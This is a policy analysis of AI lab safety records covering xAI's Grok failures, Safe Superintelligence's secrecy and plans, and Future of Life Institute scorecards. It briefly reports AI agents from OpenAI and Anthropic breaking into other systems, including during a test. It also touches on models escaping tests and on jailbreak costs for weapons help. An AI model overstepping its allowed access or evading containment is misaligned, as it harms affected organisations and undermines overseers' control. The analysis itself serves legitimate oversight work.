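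This is a good reason not to rank labs by their number of scandals. It is a weaker defence of the images, because xAI had designed Grok to post in public, and posting them where the victim and everyone else could see them was part of the harm. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his group, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised AI images on the site, and that the problem there goes well beyond Grok.

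Older labs have had incidents at least as serious. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI also released the GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the break-ins of summer 2026. Grok has not shown that kind of ability to cause damage on its own in public use.

xAI's record stands out more for what happened after each failure. Problems with Grok's instructions returned after the company had promised to fix them, and problems with images continued after it said it had stopped them. OpenAI withdrew its update to GPT-4o within days. xAI also acted within a day or so on the antisemitic posts, but it took more than a week to restrict the images, and its first restriction left them available to anyone who paid.

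### From bad posts to catastrophic risk

Sutskever's distinction between nuclear safety and "trust and safety" applies here. A lab could be relaxed about indecent pictures but strict about nerve agents, and there are signs that xAI is. By August 2026, xAI reported that Grok refused every dangerous request in the company's own biology and chemistry tests. Devin Kim, an engineer suing the company, says that Musk himself ordered proper safety testing. Spicy mode is therefore weak evidence of how xAI would handle a model that could help someone make a virus.

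The failures of control are better evidence, because preventing a catastrophe also requires a lab to know which instructions and filters are running, stop a single employee from changing them, test a model before release, and notice quickly when something goes wrong. xAI failed at each of these at least once in 2025. X's risk reports are also a bad sign, because xAI's safety framework, like those reports, relies on the company's own judgment of whether a risk is acceptable.

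xAI has usually fixed Grok after users complained. That can work for offensive posts, which people see at once and the company can delete, though it does little for someone whose altered photograph has already spread. It would not work for a biological weapon, where the first visible sign might be an outbreak months later. Good handling of Grok's next embarrassment would therefore say less about catastrophic risk than evidence that xAI had caught a serious fault before release.

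The evidence about xAI's control over Grok is also getting old. Most of the people who ran Grok in 2025 have left, and xAI says it has rebuilt itself since. It could reassure outsiders with little effort by publishing a record of who must approve changes to Grok's instructions and filters, and by letting an auditor check that nobody can skip the approval. In May 2025 someone could rewrite Grok's instructions at three in the morning without approval, and it is unclear whether the filters for weapons questions were better protected.

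## Safe Superintelligence: judging a lab that publishes almost nothing

As of early December 2026, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) does not appear to have released a model, a product or a paper. Outsiders could document Grok's failures because Grok posts in public, but SSI has nothing in public use for them to examine. They have to judge it from a few company statements, press reports about its fundraising, and one long interview with Sutskever.

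### The record since June 2024

| Date | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Sutskever, Gross and Levy found SSI | The company |
| September 2024 | SSI raises $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion | The company, except for the valuation |
| April 2025 | SSI raises $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion | Press reports, and later Sutskever |
| 29 June 2025 | Gross leaves, and Sutskever becomes chief executive and Levy president | The company |
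| 27 July 2026 | Nvidia invests and agrees to supply chips | Both companies, except for the sum |
| 26 August 2026 | An investor is reported to expect SSI's first model within days | Nobody, and no launch followed |

SSI's *Updates* (2025) covers the first funding round and the change of leadership. Sutskever confirmed the $3 billion total and the $32 billion valuation in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025. The size of Nvidia's investment is less certain. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that it was $5 billion, citing one person briefed on the deal, and that the companies had agreed the deal within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion, while the three rounds add up to $8 billion. SSI has roughly 50 employees,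 so the $8 billion total comes to about $160 million per employee.

Gross left after Meta tried to buy SSI and Sutskever refused. When Patel asked why a founder would leave a lab that was making breakthroughs, Sutskever replied that Gross had gained a lot of cash by going to Meta, and that nobody else from SSI had joined him there. That explanation is plausible, and there is no public sign that the two disagreed about safety.

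The launch rumour came from Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated it along with speculation about what the model could do. When nothing appeared, FutureSearch cut its estimated chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 from 38% to 3%.

### Could anyone show that safety was not "ahead"?

SSI promised in 2024 that its safety would always remain ahead of its capabilities, but it has not said how it would measure safety or its lead over capabilities. Nothing outsiders can see at present could show that SSI is keeping the promise. Some events could prove the promise false, such as the theft of a model's weights, a model breaking out of a test, or a former employee testifying that SSI had trained a model before anyone knew how to contain it. But outsiders would learn of these events late, perhaps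 after the harm that SSI had promised to prevent.

The Nvidia deal will give SSI about ten times as much computing power. SSI could have used the deal to make its promise easier to check, by naming the safety results it wanted before it used the new chips. In its announcement with Nvidia, it mentioned a "robustly aligned" AI but no tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a tenfold jump between models would have called for at least one test along the way.

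Sutskever's theory of alignment makes the promise harder to interpret. He told Patel that current models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He suggested that alignment might be difficult for the same reason, because a model's understanding of human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile. If so, one discovery could make models both safer and more capable, and it is unclear what it would mean for safety to be ahead. But a model could also understand human values very well without sharing them. Sutskever said the effects of much better generalisation were "still unanswerable".

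Sutskever has not decided what a safe superintelligence should want, either. He favoured one that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so this goal might not keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. His uncertainty is reasonable given how hard the question is, but a lab will find it difficult to stay ahead on safety without knowing what would count as safe.

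### How long the money protects SSI

SSI also promised that its business model would insulate it from "short-term commercial pressures". When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and the answer "will reveal itself". SSI therefore relies for that insulation on its investors' money, which will run out.

Sutskever expected it to take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. If SSI still had all $8 billion, it could spend $1.6 billion a year for five years, or $400 million a year for 20. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, the $8 billion would last about a year and a half.

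Sutskever replied that rivals divide their research among many projects and use much of their computing power to serve customers. That is fair, but ten times as much computing power will be expensive even for a lab with one project. SSI will probably need to raise money again before it finishes, and investors can ask for changes whenever it does.

Globes reported in August that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. This is weak evidence, because the article named no source for the claim and also included the launch rumour that came to nothing. There is better evidence that Sutskever can resist commercial pressure, since he refused to sell SSI to Meta. Nvidia may be harder to resist, because it provided more than half of SSI's funding and also supplies its chips.

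The clearest sign of a broken promise would be a product that SSI launched mainly to satisfy investors. But outsiders might not recognise that motive, because Sutskever now gives safety as a reason to release AI early.

### From a straight shot to "maybe"

SSI's founders planned to release nothing before superintelligence. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether SSI still intended to take this "straight shot", Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use, which he thought would teach people far more than reading about it.

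Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to see deploying AI "incrementally and in advance" as more important, and that this might affect SSI's plans. He expected a gradual release even if SSI went straight to superintelligence. Patel went further, arguing that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could think of no technology that had become safe mainly through thought.

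Sutskever imagined the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. A model like that would do much of its learning after release, so tests before release would be less useful. It might pass every test and then behave differently after months of work in a hospital. SSI would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it, but has not explained how.

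It is unclear whether SSI has changed its plans. In July 2026 it still described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one product, though it may have reused an old description. Sutskever had changed his mind at least eight months before Nvidia's investment. The two events seem to coincide in FutureSearch's account because it dates the interview to July 2026.

### The case for staying silent

Sutskever's main argument for staying out of the market is that competition is a "rat race" that forces labs into difficult trade-offs. Anthropic's history supports this argument, since the company dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals would have kept going. SSI has no customers to lose to a rival, but it could still fear that somebody else will build superintelligence first.

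SSI's silence may also slow other labs down. If SSI published a better way to train models, careless labs could use it too. Sutskever thinks even releasing a model without explaining it would help competitors, because they would learn that "something different is possible" and try to work out how.

This is a good reason to keep capabilities research private, but a much weaker reason to withhold research on how to inspect or contain models. A lab might also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. When Patel asked how models could learn in a more human way, Sutskever said he had ideas but that "circumstances" made them hard to discuss in detail. He did not say whether he was worried about safety or competitors.

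SSI also earns no revenue. This signals commitment only if SSI is giving up sales by holding back a model that people would pay for, and outsiders can't tell whether it has such a model. Mowshowitz jokes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* that once a lab has a product, people will judge it by its revenue, so it is safer not to have one. SSI's silence has not deterred investors, and its valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months while it released nothing.

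Sutskever's refusal of Meta's offer is a better signal, because he gave up a large, immediate payout. But a founder who expected a higher price later, or who wanted to be first to superintelligence, might also have refused.

### The case against it

SSI has published no safety framework, and no outside tester has publicly reported on its models. Nvidia says it obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, but Nvidia was deciding whether to invest, which is a different question from whether SSI's models are safe.

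Most of the danger in SSI's plan would come before release, when SSI might use a model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems during a test. FutureSearch expects SSI to have a frontier-class model by around June 2030 without having shown the public anything first. Perhaps only a few dozen people would then know what the model could do, and in such a small company an employee who reported a danger anonymously would be easy to identify.

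Sutskever's views on deployment are also an argument against SSI's silence. He predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI felt powerful to them, and that governments and the public would want to act once they could see its power. If SSI has a powerful model, it is withholding the kind of evidence he thinks would make people more careful. He could reply that other labs already show the public plenty of powerful AI, but he also says SSI's technical approach differs from theirs.

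Some critics doubt that SSI is close to building superintelligence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, asks what evidence Sutskever has that it is "within reach", given that he admits nobody yet knows how to build it. SSI's silence is mainly a problem for its investors unless the company is close to its goal, in which case the silence matters to everyone. Outsiders can't tell how close it is, so it would be unwise to wait for SSI to succeed before asking it for information.

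### When disclosure laws would apply

California's SB 53 would cover SSI once it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If SSI used 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, it would pass that threshold after about 116 days and the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, after about 12. Nobody outside SSI knows how many chips it uses, but the Nvidia deal makes SSI much more likely to pass both thresholds.

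SSI would then have to report serious safety incidents to California. It would not have to publish a safety framework until its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Nvidia's revenue probably doesn't count, because $5 billion would buy only about 15% of SSI at its last known valuation, too little to control it. New York's law will use the same revenue threshold from January 2027. The EU's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market. SSI could therefore build a superintelligence before any of these laws required it to publish a framework.

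New laws might close this gap. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs. It also described a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train more powerful successors. Such rules would suit SSI much better than existing ones, as long as they did not depend on a lab's revenue.

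### What SSI could disclose cheaply

SSI could tell outsiders much more without explaining how its models work:

- Whether it has trained a model with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which would help show which laws could apply.
- How its best internal model scores on one public test of capability.
- What its models may do inside the company without a person's approval, such as changing code or starting experiments.
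- Which test results would make it stop training a model.
- Who, if anyone, can overrule Sutskever.
- Which outside organisation has tested its models, and whether that organisation is free to publish its conclusions.

A capability score would also matter for any agreement between labs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders want labs to agree on these limits and require safeguards before each step up. A year earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he was not sure how to do it. Other labs could not tell whether SSI was keeping to a cap unless SSI disclosed some measure of what its models can do.

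If SSI worries that publishing its rules for stopping would reveal what it is building, it could publish only a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. If SSI released the rules years later, anyone could check that it had written them before it built the model. A lab could cheat by publishing hashes of ten sets of rules and later releasing the most flattering one, so SSI should commit to a single set at a time. The hash would not show whether SSI had followed the rules.

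To check SSI's safety promises, outsiders would need a report from an independent tester. SSI can't easily argue that its research is too secret for any outsider to see, because it has already shown some of it to Nvidia, which then invested a reported $5 billion. Letting in a safety tester would be much better evidence that SSI takes its promises seriously than showing research to Nvidia was, because a tester would bring no money and might find something embarrassing.

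## Outside scorecards and where the markers disagree

Some outside groups grade labs without being asked. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, of which only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F overall.

### How the institute grades

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts on AI safety and governance then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the grades to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the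 six domain scores.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

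The numeric scores are more reliable than the letter grades, because the July 2026 report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C+ in the text and a C in the table. There does not seem to be a newer edition as of early December 2026.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The change in rank alone means little, since only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025. But xAI also lost 0.52 points, and it would have come fifth if it had kept its old score.

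The flood of sexualised images can't explain much of that fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published before the flood. Its grades fell for governance (from D to F), information sharing (C to D), frameworks (D+ to D) and risk assessment (D to D-). One likely reason is that xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also supply evidence for others, so not answering probably lowered xAI's grades in both ways.

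xAI was also a little unlucky. For risk assessment, the reviewers saw evidence from the card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, although xAI had published the much fuller Grok 4.20 card in April. The evidence sheet lists no external testing for xAI, while the newer card mentions outside evaluators. A D- may therefore have been slightly harsh.

DeepSeek's scores show the risk of reading too much into any one edition. It gained 0.65 points in the second half of 2025 and lost 0.55 in the first half of 2026. The safety tests in its *Nature* paper may explain part of the rise, but the fall is hard to explain by anything DeepSeek did. The reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that publish almost nothing on governance. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Near the bottom of the table, a change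 of half a point may therefore partly reflect how reviewers treat missing evidence.

### Why the three youngest companies failed

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are also the only three of the nine founded since 2023. If three of the nine had failed at random, the chance of its being exactly the three youngest would be 1 in 84. That is unlikely to be luck, though anyone who looks for a pattern after seeing the grades has a good chance of finding one.

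The three companies' youth is a weak explanation for their scores. They were 35 to 39 months old when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and Anthropic published its first safety policy at 32 months. Anthropic was 47 months old when it got a C in the first edition, in December 2024, as United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* reported. xAI's score has also fallen as the company has aged.

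Differences in funding explain the scores even less. By January 2026, xAI had raised about $42 billion, including $5 billion of debt. Z.ai scored about the same as Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to a far richer company. Some of what the failing companies lacked, such as a published whistleblower policy, would also have cost very little.

National rules can't be the main cause either, because the three companies come from the United States, China and Europe. The two other Chinese companies each got a D-. Chinese law may even have helped DeepSeek. A national standard requires watermarks on AI-generated content, and the institute credited DeepSeek with watermarking on that basis.

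A more serious possibility is that the reviewers rewarded disclosure rather than safety. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. As a rough check, averaging the letter grades for the five domains other than information sharing gives xAI 0.34, DeepSeek 0.14 and Mistral 0. They are still the bottom three, but most of those five domains also depend on published documents.

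*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) graded companies only on how much they disclose about their models, including training data and use. Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists Anthropic at 46 out of 100, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35, DeepSeek at 32, Meta at 31, Alibaba at 26 and Mistral at 18. The rank correlation between these scores and the same seven companies' safety grades is 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. This could be because careful companies disclose more, or because the safety reviewers were largely grading disclosure.

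Anthropic's grade for its safety framework supports the same conclusion. It rose from C+ to B- between the two latest editions, even though Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in that time. One reviewer complained that dropping it had undermined frameworks "across the board". The new framework was more detailed, which seems to have raised the grade more than the dropped commitment lowered it.

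Tests of the models themselves are the best way to separate safety from disclosure, because anyone with access can run them. The institute collected results from several such tests in May 2026. HELM Safety combines five tests, including one on resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. The Center for AI Safety's average covers six tests, including ones on honesty under pressure and dangerous virology questions.

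| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Mistral's model came last on all three measures, so the company's low grade is not just a penalty for disclosing little. Grok did about as well as Gemini, even though Google DeepMind's overall score was three times xAI's. Two of Gemini's figures look wrong. Its HELM average omits a zero on a social bias test and would be 0.70 with it included. Its AIR-Bench average is lower than all four scores it is meant to summarise, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. If both averages were corrected, Grok would be ahead of Gemini on two of the three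 measures and slightly behind on the other.

A later comparison also put the two models close together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported what it would cost an attacker to reliably get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. The gap between xAI and Google in the institute's index therefore comes mostly from documents, governance and incidents, not from how well their models resist misuse.

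Grok's scores also vary widely around its average. It failed to refuse 44% of the dangerous virology questions, close to Claude's 42%, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's models refused none. But in tests of attacks on AI agents, Grok scored 90 on a scale where lower is better, almost as bad as those two. It scored 48 on MASK, the honesty test, just inside the 50% limit that xAI's framework set at the time. A month earlier, xAI had reported 27% for Grok 4.20. The two figures are for different models, but the gap is still a good reason for outsiders to run the test.

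No single explanation fits all three companies. The explanation based on priorities fits Mistral best, because its leaders play down catastrophic risk, its model did badly on the tests, and it has not published the framework it promised. xAI's models do better on the tests than its grade suggests, and it lost marks largely for how it is run. DeepSeek is the hardest to judge. Its model is weak on some tests, but much of its grade depends on documents it hasn't published and may not have.

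Other scorecards rank the labs in a similar order, but they are not independent of this one. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, xAI 3% and DeepSeek 1%. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first. The institute takes part of its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch and its framework indicators from SaferAI, so the three scorecards will tend to share mistakes.

### The three labs without a grade

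The institute chose companies mainly for having highly capable models, judged by a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and for continuing to invest in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection had not released a model.

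A lab can therefore avoid a bad grade by releasing nothing, as Safe Superintelligence has done. The index may also make new labs as a group look worse than they are, because it doesn't grade Thinking Machines and Reflection, the more careful of the labs that publish weights. It covers only three of these six labs, so it doesn't show that labs founded since 2023 neglect safety.

Reflection might do well on one indicator where all nine companies did badly. None of them reported a trial measuring how much their graded model helps people do something dangerous. Reflection ran a small trial for Beam, but it compared two AI models, while the institute looks for a comparison between people with AI and people without it. Reflection and Thinking Machines would lose marks for publishing weights because users can train away the safeguards, but would gain some because users can run the model privately.

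Safe Superintelligence would struggle to score well even if it became more open. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Safe Superintelligence is unlikely to endorse that call, because superintelligence is the only product it plans to make.

Newer scorecards may fill some of the gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), published a day later, reported on another scorecard, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents and the worst results among open-weight models. A lab can't raise its score on these tests by publishing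 a better policy. But they measure models rather than companies, so they can't assess a lab that hasn't released a model.

### Nine markers for six labs

The table below gives the position in early December 2026 unless another date is shown. "Not applicable" means the lab had no real chance to show the marker, for instance because it had no model. "Not known" means public evidence doesn't settle the question. "None found" means the institute looked and found nothing.

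| Marker | Safe Superintelligence | xAI | Thinking Machines | Reflection | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments (February 2025) | No | Yes | Not applicable | No | Yes | No |
| Signed the EU Code (September 2026) | Not applicable | Safety chapter only | No | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Has a safety framework | No | Yes | Promised | Yes, outlined in the Beam report | No (June 2026) | No (June 2026) |
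| Published safety results by release | Not applicable | Sometimes | Yes | Not known | None found (June 2026) | None found (June 2026) |
| Used outside testers | Not known | Yes, unnamed | Yes, named | Yes, named | None found (June 2026) | None found (June 2026) |
| Published safety research | No | No (May 2026) | Borderline | Borderline | No (May 2026) | No (May 2026) |
| Has a substantial safety team | Not known | No (2025) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
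| Someone can overrule the founders | Not known | No | No, by 2025 reports | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Serious incidents in public use | Not applicable | Yes, repeated | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Twenty of the 54 cells are "not known" or "not applicable". Safe Superintelligence has six of them and xAI has none. xAI's record looks worse partly because outsiders can see much more of it. Nobody has comparable evidence about DeepSeek's safety staff or who could overrule Liang Wenfeng.

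Adding up the good marks would give a misleading ranking. xAI would come first with four, for its two signatures, its framework and its outside testers, although it is the only lab here with a known series of serious incidents. xAI can have both a framework and repeated incidents because the framework mainly covers catastrophic risks, and most of Grok's public failures were of other kinds. But xAI also broke a limit in the framework when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

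Mistral signed both pledges but had no public framework in June 2026. Reflection uses a framework, though it signed neither pledge. Thinking Machines has signed nothing and has only promised a framework, yet it named its testers and published some safety results on the day it released Inkling. The founders' stated purpose isn't a reliable guide to a lab's marks either. Safe Superintelligence was founded to build safe AI, but like DeepSeek, it has no confirmed good marks.

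### Which markers travel together

Of the labs covered here, only xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, and only they signed at least part of the EU Code. That probably reflects timing and markets more than attitudes to risk.

Outside testing and published safety results also occur together among the five labs that have released models. But outsiders usually learn about the testers from the same report that contains the results, so the two are nearly the same observation. A lab that used outside testers but didn't disclose it would appear to have neither.

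Signatures and frameworks seem to vary independently, though six labs are too few to be sure. xAI has both, Mistral has only the signatures, Reflection has only a framework, and the other three have neither. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found that openness doesn't guarantee transparency. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, fell from 55 to 18 in the transparency index. The average score also fell, from 58 to 40, partly because the researchers had changed the criteria.

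Outside testing may soon be weaker evidence of labs' motives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House body had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear which of the six labs the deadline covers.

Six labs are too few to establish any of these patterns. Nine markers make 36 pairs. If a coin toss decided every marker at every lab, any given pair would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching at all six labs or differing at all six, so luck alone would produce about one such pair on average. The labs also differ in age, country, wealth and whether they publish weights, so even a real pattern could have several causes. The disagreements between markers are safer to rely on, because one lab is enough to show that two markers don't always agree.
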